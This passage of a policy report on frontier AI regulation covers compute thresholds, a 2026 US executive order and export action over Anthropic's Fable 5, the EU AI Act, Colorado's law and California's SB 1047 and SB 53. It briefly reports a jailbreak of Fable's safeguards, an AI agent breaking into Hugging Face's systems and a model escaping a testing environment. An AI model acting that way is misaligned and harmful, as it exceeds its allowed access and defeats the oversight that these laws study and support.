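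Defenders of compute thresholds usually reply that a threshold only selects which models deserve a closer look, and should work alongside tests for dangerous abilities, checks on later training, incident reports and a power to change the criteria. The 2023 order included some of this, since it set a lower threshold for biological models and told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. The proposed rule counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training. But it applied the threshold to a "training run", so a company might have argued that each stage was a separate run, a gap that SB 53 closes.

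The reply is convincing for a reporting duty, because a mistake does little harm, such as wasting some staff time on an unnecessary report. A ban on training that relied on the same number would be harder to defend, since it could stop a harmless model and let a dangerous one through. A threshold also has to be kept up to date, and Trump ended Commerce's duty to do that when he revoked the order.

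### Executive action in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities, and the Trump administration began working on its own oversight of frontier models. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026), the White House pulled a first draft of an order on 21 May after Trump reportedly worried that it would hold American companies back against Chinese rivals. That draft reportedly asked developers to share models with the government for up to 90 days before release. The version Trump signed on 2 June, Executive Order 14409, cut this to 30 days.

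The order uses a different trigger from Biden's. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), agencies must develop a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Companies may then give the government 30 days to examine such a model before they share it with other trusted partners, such as firms that run critical infrastructure. A capability test measures the danger more directly than a count of operations does, but it can't be run until a model exists, and outsiders can't check what threshold a classified test uses. The research service also warns that developers could decline to take part and that 30 days may be too short.

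The order includes a statement that it does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. Just Security argues that to impose either, the administration would have needed a new law or an existing statutory power, which the order does not invoke.

Ten days later the Commerce Department turned to export controls. Anthropic says in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that a letter it received on 12 June barred all foreign nationals, including foreign employees of Anthropic, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer to be sure of complying. It understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic considered the jailbreak narrow and said it revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. The company accepted that the government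 should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted this done through a transparent process set out in statute.

The legal basis was weaker than Biden's. The Defense Production Act explicitly lets the president demand information, whereas export law covers the "release" of technology to foreigners. A person who types a question into Fable never receives its weights or code. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the Commerce bureau said in 2016 that potential access was not a release. Commerce could answer that rivals can use a model's replies to train a copy. The essay finds this unpersuasive because the rule on releases to foreigners inside the United States excludes compiled software, even though people can reverse engineer that too with effort. The letter also cited a regulation on military-intelligence users from particular countries, but the letter applied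 to foreigners of every nationality. The company Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June.

Commerce lifted the controls a week later, after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Access began to return on 1 July. Officials had taken two leading models off the market within hours and reversed the decision in under three weeks. No US legislature had given them the power to remove models for safety reasons.

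In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress, Adam Conner argues that these events together amount to licensing without a statute. Two weeks after the Anthropic letter, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that officials had approved a wider release. Conner reasons that after what happened to Anthropic, no developer could treat such a request as optional. In early August the administration reportedly finished the framework that the June order called for, but did not publish it.

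The sequence supports Conner's reading, though OpenAI's motive is an inference. A case in which a developer refused a request and then suffered for it would be stronger evidence. Anthropic is not clearly such a case, because by its own account it had worked with the government on testing Fable's safeguards for weeks before the launch. Conner also accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. The main complaint is that power without public rules would let an administration favour one company over another. The proposed remedy is a statute that allows temporary restrictions, subject to disclosure and court review.

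Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the result the worst version of licensing because the decision was arbitrary and came after release. Some in the industry wanted a return to Biden-style regulation, according to PYMNTS's *Tech Companies Scramble to Respond to Shifting White House AI Policies* (2026).

In October, Conner (2026) raised questions that the secrecy had left open in *The Many Open Questions*, an article for the legal site Lawfare, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether companies may still share models with foreign governments. Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, had already sued to enforce its request for information about the framework, Allen (2026) reported in September in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*.

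## Comprehensive statutes in the European Union and Colorado

The European Union and Colorado both passed broad AI laws in 2024, a year before California passed SB 53. The EU's AI Act applies in 27 countries and covers uses of AI from hiring software to medical devices. Colorado's law covered automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and other matters. Both laws show that broad bills can pass, but by August 2026 legislators had postponed the widest duties in the EU's law and repealed those in Colorado's, before either set took effect.

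### How the AI Act came to cover general-purpose models

The AI Act was originally designed to regulate particular uses of AI. The EU published an AI strategy in 2018 and a white paper in February 2020, as Ritchie and colleagues recount, and the European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021, well before ChatGPT or the pause letter. The proposal banned a few practices, such as social scoring by governments, and set detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants. Most other AI faced few rules or none. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation* (2026) likens the Act to product-safety law, in which a manufacturer checks a product against requirements before selling it. A large language model fits this scheme poorly because it has no single purpose, and its developer may not know that a customer is using it to screen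 job applicants.

The member states' governments agreed on their position in December 2022, a week after ChatGPT's release. They wanted to extend some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems but left the details to the Commission. The European Parliament went further in June 2023 and voted for separate duties on developers of foundation models. Twelve of its members had promised such rules two months earlier, in their reply to the pause letter.

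Both the governments and the Parliament had to approve the bill, and in November 2023 France, Germany and Italy objected. In a joint paper they argued that the risks lay in applications of AI, not in the technology itself. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct", under which developers would publish a description of each model and face no penalties at first. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany, both promising developers, had lobbied against strict rules for models.

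Negotiators reached a compromise on 8 December. Under the Act, all providers of general-purpose models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Heavier duties apply to models with "systemic risk", roughly the potential for large-scale harm across the EU. The Act presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate models below the threshold. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, including by trying to make them misbehave. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the models and their hardware from attack.

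The threshold is a tenth of the usual US figure. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens needs about

6 × (2 × 10^11) × 10^13 = 1.2 × 10^25 operations,

which is enough for the EU's heavier duties but far too little for SB 53. Apart from this lower threshold, the systemic-risk provisions look much like a targeted bill inside a broad statute. The idea of self-regulation partly survived too, since providers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the duties and the fines are in the Act.

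### The code of practice

The Act lists the duties for systemic-risk models in a few lines. The code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published on 10 July 2025, explains how to carry them out. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter applies only to the most advanced models.

A provider that signs the safety chapter must write a framework for managing risk and decide in advance what level of risk it will accept. It must also send a report on each model to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. The provider must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control over a model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The Act requires incident reports "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines ranging from two days for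 a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to fifteen days for serious harm to a person's health.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the code also requires providers to assign responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and giving assurance that the system works. Providers must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. SB 53 also requires developers to publish a framework but leaves far more of its content to them.

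*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories of the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code went beyond the Act and created legal uncertainty. Meta still has the same legal duties but must show in another way that it meets them.

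### What the Digital Omnibus changed

On 19 November 2025, less than sixteen months after the Act entered into force, the Commission proposed to amend it. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the first high-risk duties were due to begin.

| Part of the AI Act | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
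| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Commission's power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Bans on AI that makes sexual images of people without consent, or child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

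The postponement gives companies more time and also exempts more systems. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. Under the original timetable, a company that first sold a hiring tool in November 2026 would have had to meet the high-risk requirements from the first sale. Now it can keep selling the same tool after December 2027 without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

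Legislators also softened some duties permanently. Companies no longer have to ensure that their staff understand AI well enough, only to take measures to support that understanding. They also moved machinery from the Act's main requirements to its own sector's rules. The Commission had already dropped a companion proposal on liability in 2025.

Other changes made the law stricter. The ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude pictures of real people, covers systems built for that purpose and systems that foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The AI Office gained powers to inspect companies and impose daily penalties over certain AI systems, including those whose provider also made the underlying model. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to mistake the amendment for a general pause.

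The Omnibus did not change the duties for general-purpose models, but it removed the Commission's power to approve a code of practice through a binding measure, on the grounds that such codes have limited legal effect. Companies can still rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

These duties are arguably durable law. In July 2025 the heads of more than forty European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year delay covering general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems. The Commission refused, and the duties for models began on 2 August. Opponents had another chance to delay these duties during the Omnibus and failed again. The resistance of November 2023 is not evidence of durability, because the law had not yet been adopted.

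### The first months of enforcement

For a year, the duties applied to companies but the Commission could not punish violations. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, officials spent that year in "technical compliance dialogues" with providers, which remain their preferred method. Since 2 August 2026, they have also been able to demand information, examine models, order companies to reduce risks, fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have models withdrawn from the market. The EU has a statutory procedure for withdrawal, whereas the Trump administration had to stretch export law to force one on Anthropic in June.

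Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Providers of systemic-risk models received extra questions. By then the Office also had a serious incident to consider from July, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Brando Benifei, an MEP who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article by 高 (2026) for the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

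In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for further details, including how many incidents had occurred, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed afterwards. Uuk (2026), writing for the Future of Life Institute, describes these questions in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. Asking questions is a much weaker step than imposing a fine. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raises doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes from a testing environment. Much of the Act applies to products on the EU market, and a model still in testing may not be one.

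Staffing is another limit. A Commission official told Soares that the AI Office had 145 employees, of whom 34 worked on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil-society groups argue that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations and that the EU needs the means to check them. The rules for models have survived politically, but they have not yet forced an unwilling company to make a visible change.

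### Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's Senate Bill 24-205, known as the Colorado AI Act, in May 2024. The law concerned algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful unequal treatment from the use of an AI system. It applied to AI that was a substantial factor in decisions about education, employment, lending, government services, health care, housing, insurance or legal services. Developers and the businesses using their systems had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Most businesses using the systems also had to maintain a risk-management programme, complete regular impact assessments and report any discrimination they discovered to the attorney general.

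These duties applied to employers, banks and hospitals as well as technology companies. The law covered a frontier model only if someone used it for such a decision, and it did not address catastrophic risk. Colorado's experience is therefore some evidence of how broad AI laws fare, but it shows little about the appeal of arguments for AI safety.

Polis had doubts about the law from the start. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) quotes his concern about a "complex compliance regime" for companies in the state. In his signing letter he also objected that the law covered discriminatory results regardless of intent, and he urged legislators to revise it before it took effect. He signed expecting changes, as Hochul later did with the RAISE Act, but unlike her he had no agreed text for them.

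The law was due to take effect in February 2026. Legislators failed to agree on amendments in their regular 2025 session, so Polis called a special session that August, partly to try again. They still could not agree on the substance, so they delayed the law to 30 June 2026. Then xAI sued in federal court to block it, the Trump administration also opposed it, and Colorado's attorney general agreed temporarily not to enforce it. On 14 May 2026, Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced the 2024 law before its duties took effect. The replacement takes effect on 1 January 2027.

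CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* names Senator Robert Rodriguez, a main sponsor of the 2024 law, among the sponsors of its replacement. The new bill passed both houses by large majorities. A main sponsor of the original law therefore helped to negotiate the retreat from it, so the change was not simply a victory for the law's opponents.

Under the 2024 law, a company that uses software to rank job applicants would have had to assess the software for discrimination before anyone complained. Under the new law, it must tell applicants that it uses the software. If the software materially influences a rejection, the company must explain the software's role within 30 days. The applicant can ask the company to correct false data and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider the decision. Software developers must give their customers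 technical documentation. Only the attorney general can enforce these rules, and until 2030 a company usually gets 60 days to fix a violation before enforcement.

In *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026), EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, regrets the loss of important safety and testing requirements. The law still covers a wide range of decisions, as Morrison Foerster's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) points out. Legislators reduced companies' obligations much more than they reduced the number of companies covered. Even the reduced law is not secure, because the court's pause on enforcement also covers it until two weeks after a ruling on xAI's request for an injunction.

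### Breadth, missing standards and cost

Both histories suggest that a broad statute can pass and then lose its widest duties before they apply, though the EU has only postponed most of these duties. Another reason for the delay, according to the Omnibus, is that national authorities and technical standards were late. The standards tell companies how to meet general requirements such as accuracy. The Omnibus argues that applying the duties on time would have made compliance much more expensive.

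The facts largely support this. The European standards bodies missed their 2025 deadline, and by March 2026, seven months after the deadline for doing so, only eight member states had told the Commission who their central contact was, according to Yicai. The rules for general-purpose models needed neither the standards nor the national authorities, because the AI Office enforces them centrally and the code of practice took the place of a standard. The code was two months late but came out before the duties began.

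However, the missing standards were largely a result of the law's breadth. The EU needed so many standards and authorities because one law covered exam software, border control, lifts and medical devices. A law for a few model developers could rely on one office and one code.

A rule with wide coverage can still survive if the duty is light. Since 2 August 2026, companies across the EU have had to tell people when they are talking to a chatbot, and legislators did not postpone this. They allowed four extra months only for adding machine-readable marks to the output of systems already on sale. But they weakened the staff-training duty, which had applied since February 2025 and was not waiting on any missing standard, because they thought it too burdensome, particularly for smaller companies.

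In Colorado, the lack of standards explains very little, because the 2024 law pointed companies to a risk-management framework that the US standards agency had already published. Byte Back (2026), a blog on privacy law, lists the main criticisms as the law's broad scope, the burden on businesses and uncertainty about compliance. Legislators responded by removing the expensive internal procedures and keeping most of the scope, which suggests that cost was the larger problem. The lawsuit and federal pressure may have pushed them further than cost alone would have.

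Breadth probably also mattered because it gave thousands of ordinary businesses a reason to lobby. But narrow laws have committed opponents too. R Street Institute's *The AI Terrible Ten* puts Colorado's law first in its list of the worst state AI policies, but it also lists New York's RAISE Act, which covers only a handful of developers.

The two retreats may also be connected. Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) cites the EU's agreement to delay its Act as one sign of the worries about overregulation that led Colorado to act. EU negotiators reached that agreement only in May 2026, too late to have started Colorado's revision, but the Commission had proposed the delay six months earlier. If the EU's retreat encouraged Colorado's legislators, the two cases are weaker evidence about broad laws than two independent failures would be.

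## California's SB 1047 and its veto

SB 1047 would have applied to far fewer companies than the European and Colorado laws. Senator Scott Wiener introduced it on 7 February 2024. When legislators passed it that August, probably no existing model was large enough to fall under it. Much of the technology industry still opposed it, as did prominent members of Wiener's own party in Congress. Legislators rewrote large parts of the bill to answer objections, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September.

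The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action sponsored SB 1047, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The Action Fund is the political arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the one-sentence statement on extinction a year earlier.

### Which models and which harms

The final text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million. Developers would have calculated the cost from market prices for rented computing power. A company that fine-tuned another developer's covered model would have had the same duties if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

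The bill would have covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. If 10^26 operations cost exactly $100 million and computing then became half as expensive, the bill would apply only above 2 × 10^26 operations. The cost threshold would therefore have kept smaller companies out as computing became cheaper. From 2027 the state's Government Operations Agency would have updated the computing threshold every year, but it could not have lowered the cost threshold, which was to rise with inflation.

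The bill aimed to prevent "critical harm", which it defined as any of the following:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon that a model helped someone create or use
- mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, if a model carried them out or gave precise instructions
- the same amount of harm from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime for a person
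- other grave harms to public safety of comparable severity

The bill excluded harm that came from information an ordinary person could reasonably find elsewhere, and harm to which the model had not materially contributed. It did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass casualties".

### The duties

SB 1047 required a developer, before training a covered model, to protect it against theft and misuse, be able to shut it down promptly, and adopt a written safety and security protocol. The protocol had to describe how the developer would test for the risk of critical harm and when it would shut the model down. The developer had to follow the protocol and publish a copy with trade secrets and dangerous details removed.

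The bill would have required developers to test a model and add safeguards before releasing it, and would have barred release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained. Developers would also have had to report safety incidents to the attorney general within 72 hours, have a senior officer sign an annual statement of compliance and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. Cloud companies would have had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

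Under the bill, companies could not stop employees from telling the attorney general or the Labor Commissioner about violations. Employees could also report an unreasonable risk of critical harm even if their employer had broken no law. These protections covered contractors and unpaid safety advisers too, and companies had to set up a channel for anonymous internal complaints.

### The liability clause

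The bill required developers to take "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, rather than making them pay for all harm that their models caused. A court would consider the quality of a developer's safety protocol, whether the developer had followed it, how it compared with those of similar developers, and how rigorously the developer had investigated the risks, but none of these factors was decisive. Developers could not use contracts to pass their liability on to customers.

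Suppose a developer spent $200 million on computing power, and an attacker used the model to disable a power grid, causing $800 million of damage. The attorney general would have to show that a violation by the developer had caused the harm, such as skipping tests its own protocol required. The maximum penalty would be $20 million (10% of the computing cost) for a first violation and $60 million (30%) for a later one. The attorney general could also seek damages, which might be much larger. If the developer had taken reasonable care and met its other duties, it would owe nothing under the bill, although victims could still sue under existing law.

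Penalties required actual harm or an imminent threat to public safety. Any death, injury or property damage caused by a violation was enough, even if the harm was not "critical". The attorney general could also seek an injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, without waiting for harm.

### How the text changed

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) required a developer to decide before training whether it could "reasonably exclude" the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability. If so, it could make a "positive safety determination" and certify it, under penalty of perjury, to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division. Otherwise it had to take precautions until it could make one. By 16 April, the Legislature had replaced the determination with a "limited duty exemption".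 The August text had neither and gave every covered developer the same duties.

The Assembly Appropriations Committee made the largest changes to SB 1047 in mid-August. Anthropic (2024) had sent the committee a long list of requested changes on 23 July. It did not support the bill as it stood but promised to support it if legislators made all of them.

| Provision | February text | Anthropic's request in July | August text |
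|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | New Frontier Model Division | Abolish it | No division; an existing agency and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models take some of its powers |
| Perjury | Applies to safety certifications | Remove it | No perjury clause |
| Civil penalties | For any violation | Before harm, only for lacking or ignoring a protocol, lying about it, or imminent catastrophic risk | Only after harm or an imminent threat |
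| Injunctions | Only after harm or an imminent threat | Same limits as for penalties | At any time |
| Safety protocol as a factor in judging reasonable care | Only in model jury instructions | Add it | Included |
| Uniform public prices for models and computing | Required | Remove the rule | No such rule |
| Checks on cloud customers | Required | Remove them | Required |
| Deadline for incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours |
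| Whistleblower protection for contractors | None | Leave contractors out | Included |
| Independent audits | "As appropriate" | No request | Every year |

The amendments clearly weakened the bill overall by removing a dedicated regulator, criminal liability for false certifications and most penalties that applied before harm occurred. But they also made some parts stricter. The February text made outside audits largely optional and allowed injunctions only in response to harm or an imminent threat. The August text required annual outside audits and removed that condition on injunctions.

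In a letter to Newsom on 21 August, Anthropic (2024) said the amended bill was about halfway between the original and the version it wanted. It now thought the benefits "likely outweigh" the costs but was not certain, and it did not ask him to sign. It still worried about early injunctions and how the state would regulate auditors. It favoured the bill mainly because companies would have to adopt safety protocols and be honest about them.

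Some people worried about catastrophic risk criticized Anthropic's July proposal, under which the state would punish companies mainly after a catastrophe instead of deciding in advance what precautions they should take. A commenter on *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB-1047 amendments*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this part particularly concerning. A company can't compensate people for a disaster that costs more than the company is worth, which makes it difficult to rely on deterrence. Anthropic answered that nobody yet knew which precautions worked, so the state could easily require the wrong ones.

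### Supporters and opponents

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell supported the bill, arguing that the risks were serious and the requirements modest. Elon Musk, whose company xAI trains large models, said in late August that California should probably pass the bill. The actors' union SAG-AFTRA, whose members had gone on strike in 2023 partly over AI, asked Newsom to sign. So did more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies.

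OpenAI opposed the bill and argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. It warned that the bill could drive companies and engineers out of California. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer, Rob Sherman, wrote to lawmakers that the bill would endanger open-source models and "rely on standards that do not exist", as the European Audiovisual Observatory reported. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) told Wiener on 2 August that the bill would discourage investment and weaken the United States' technological lead. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress, also opposed it.

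Several Democrats in Congress also criticized the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August, and Ro Khanna, who represents part of Silicon Valley, issued a critical statement on 13 August. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce cited both when it asked Newsom for a veto. Members of Congress also wrote to Newsom on 15 August. In a letter to the Assembly's speaker on 19 August, the House Science Committee Democrats (2024) acknowledged the amendments but still saw "substantial problems" with the bill's basic design.

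Many open-source developers, who publish their models' weights for anyone to copy and change, feared that the bill would make them responsible for what strangers did with their work. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued that the bill would harm open-source development and academic research. On the day of the veto, Newsom named Li to a group of experts who would advise on AI risk, according to California Compute.

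In July, Anthropic attributed much of this opposition to provisions that did little for safety, such as the pricing rule, and said that removing them could broaden support. Legislators removed several of them and Anthropic became more favourable, but OpenAI, the business groups and the members of Congress did not change sides. A partial explanation, from Anthropic's August letter, is that the bill's supporters took the problem seriously only "very late in the process". Many opponents may also simply have objected to state rules on frontier models, in which case earlier amendments would not have won them over.

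### Checking claims about the bill

Each side accused the other of misdescribing the bill. Wiener wrote to Andreessen Horowitz on 1 July about its public comments, and the firm replied by letter in August. Some claims about the bill were true of the February version but not of the version that passed.

The claim that developers could go to jail had some basis at first. The February text would have expanded the crime of perjury, so a developer who knowingly lied in a safety certification could have been prosecuted. An honest mistake about a model's abilities is not perjury. The final text had no perjury clause and provided only for civil remedies such as fines, damages and injunctions.

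The final text of SB 1047 applied to a start-up only if it spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning one. The February text had no cost threshold and also covered any model expected to perform about as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. As methods improved, a small company might have reached that performance cheaply and been covered. Even under the final text, start-ups could have suffered indirectly if large companies had stopped publishing models for them to build on.

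The final text of SB 1047 defined a full shutdown as covering only models that the developer controlled, so open-source developers would not have had to shut down copies on other people's computers. The February definition had covered all copies in the possession "of a person", without specifying which person.

However, developers still had to take reasonable care that modified copies did not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This is harder for an open model, because users can remove its safeguards and the developer can't recall it. Read literally, the bill's definition of a modified copy excluded versions that someone had fine-tuned for less than $10 million, although cheap fine-tuning is a common way to remove safeguards. The exclusion was probably a drafting mistake.

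Meta was largely right that the standards did not exist. Annual audits were to begin on 1 January 2026, but the state had until 1 January 2027 to issue binding rules for auditors and its first guidance on preventing critical harm. Developers might have spent a year paying for audits before anyone had settled how to conduct them. The EU's AI Act had a similar problem, but SB 1047's would have affected only a few large companies.

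### The votes

The Assembly passed the bill on 28 August by 48 votes to 16, according to the official record, the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024). The Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly* gives 49 to 15, which adds up to the same total, so one member may have switched from yes to no after the announcement. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* gives 41 to 9, which looks like a count from before everyone had voted.

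The Senate, which had first passed the bill in May, approved the amended text on 29 August. Senator Scott Wiener's office announced the vote as 29 to 9, while *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, a copy of the Wikipedia article on the bill, gives 30 to 9. Overriding a veto would have required 27 votes in the 40-seat Senate, fewer than the bill had received by either count, and 54 in the 80-seat Assembly, where 48 members had voted for it.

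### Newsom's objections

In his veto message, Newsom (2024) accepted much of the case for regulation. He agreed with Wiener that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted" and that bad actors should face enforceable consequences. He also disagreed with people who thought California had no role. Contrary to one of OpenAI's main arguments, he wrote that rules for California alone "may well be warranted", especially if Congress did not act.

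Newsom's main objection was that the bill judged models by their size and cost instead of their actual risks. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law that covered only the largest ones could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether an AI system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He wanted regulation to be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

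A bill that met Newsom's stated objections would have covered more companies, including small developers and perhaps businesses that use AI for important decisions, as Colorado's law did. Yet many opponents wanted the opposite. After the veto, the California Chamber of Commerce thanked Newsom and argued that the bill would have stifled innovation (CalChamber, 2024).

Newsom's point about small models is reasonable. Biological models, for example, might be dangerous at a fraction of the cost, and Biden's executive order set a lower computing threshold for them. The state agency could have lowered SB 1047's computing threshold, but the $100 million cost threshold would still have excluded such models. The February text had covered any model with similar general performance to a large one, whatever its size. Legislators dropped that rule and added the cost threshold to protect start-ups. These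 changes made the bill depend more on model size, which Newsom then criticised.

The point about use is weaker. A law that covered only high-risk uses, such as those in hospitals or power stations, would miss the danger of someone asking an ordinary chatbot for help with a biological weapon. The bill's safety duties also applied to the developers of large models, not to every business that used one, and its release ban covered only critical harm.

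### Why Newsom vetoed it

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and does not consider how a model is used. Unless his experts changed his mind in the meantime, the objection to size in his veto message cannot have been decisive.

The economic explanation has better support. Early in his veto message, Newsom noted that 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies were in California, and he later warned against "curtailing the very innovation" that serves the public. At a technology conference in mid-September, he had said he worried about a chilling effect, particularly on open-source developers. Economic concerns would also explain why he accepted SB 53, which could not keep a model off the market.

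The bill's supporters blamed the industry's political influence. The Los Angeles Times mentioned the industry's opposition in its headline, *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Economic Security California Action's *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024) presented the veto as a defeat for accountability of large technology companies. Lobbying probably mattered, but it is hard to separate from the economic explanation, because a governor who feared for California's economy would have listened to the companies even without political pressure. No public record shows that a particular company or donor changed Newsom's decision, and the industry was not entirely united, since Musk supported the bill and Anthropic cautiously favoured it.

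Opposition from Democrats in Congress made a veto politically easier, because Newsom could reject a bill his own party had passed in Sacramento without appearing to side only with business. This does not show that they persuaded him, and he did not mention them in his veto message.

Newsom signed other AI bills that month, "over a dozen" by his count and 17 according to California Compute. He described them as dealing with "specific, known risks", and the veto message lists deepfakes, threats to elections and online privacy among the subjects of that year's AI legislation. Signing these bills rules out a general hostility to AI regulation. It is consistent with a preference for regulating harms that had already appeared, but also with a wish to avoid large burdens on frontier developers, because a rule on deepfakes burdens them much less than audits and a possible ban on release. He could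 also point to the signed bills if anyone accused him of doing nothing.

Newsom objected to which models the bill covered and to what their developers would have to do. He did not complain about the drafting, although Anthropic found some provisions ambiguous and the definition of modified copies was faulty.

The bill's sponsors, Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action, called the veto a setback in *Governor Newsom Vetoes AI Safety Bill SB 1047, Disappointing Advocates* (2024). They credited the bill with bringing AI safety to the forefront of a national movement and promised to keep working on legislation.

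## California's SB 53

After Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, Senator Wiener introduced SB 53 in 2025, which required much less. The legislature was much the same, and Newsom signed the bill on 29 September, exactly a year after the veto.

### The governor's expert group

Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models in September 2024. Fei-Fei Li, who had criticised SB 1047, led it with Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. The group published a draft in March 2025 and a final version on 17 June, after receiving public comments, according to Inside Global Tech (2025).

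*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) recommended a "trust but verify" approach. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a Carnegie report that Cuéllar also worked on, explains that companies design their own safety practices under this approach because they have most of the expertise. They disclose the evidence behind those practices, and public bodies check what they disclose.

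The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection quotes the group's main recommendations. The group recommended requiring developers to report harmful incidents and letting users report them voluntarily. It said whistleblower protection might extend to conduct that is dangerous but legal. The group compared AI developers to tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer. It stressed independent evaluation and advised against using company size to decide which developers to cover, because small firms can build powerful models.

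The group said very little about who should pay when a model causes harm. SB 53 also does little to address this, and it has no equivalent of SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care. The closest it comes is a non-binding finding that safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care". People harmed by a model can still sue under existing law.

### What the law requires

SB 53 defines two groups of companies. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

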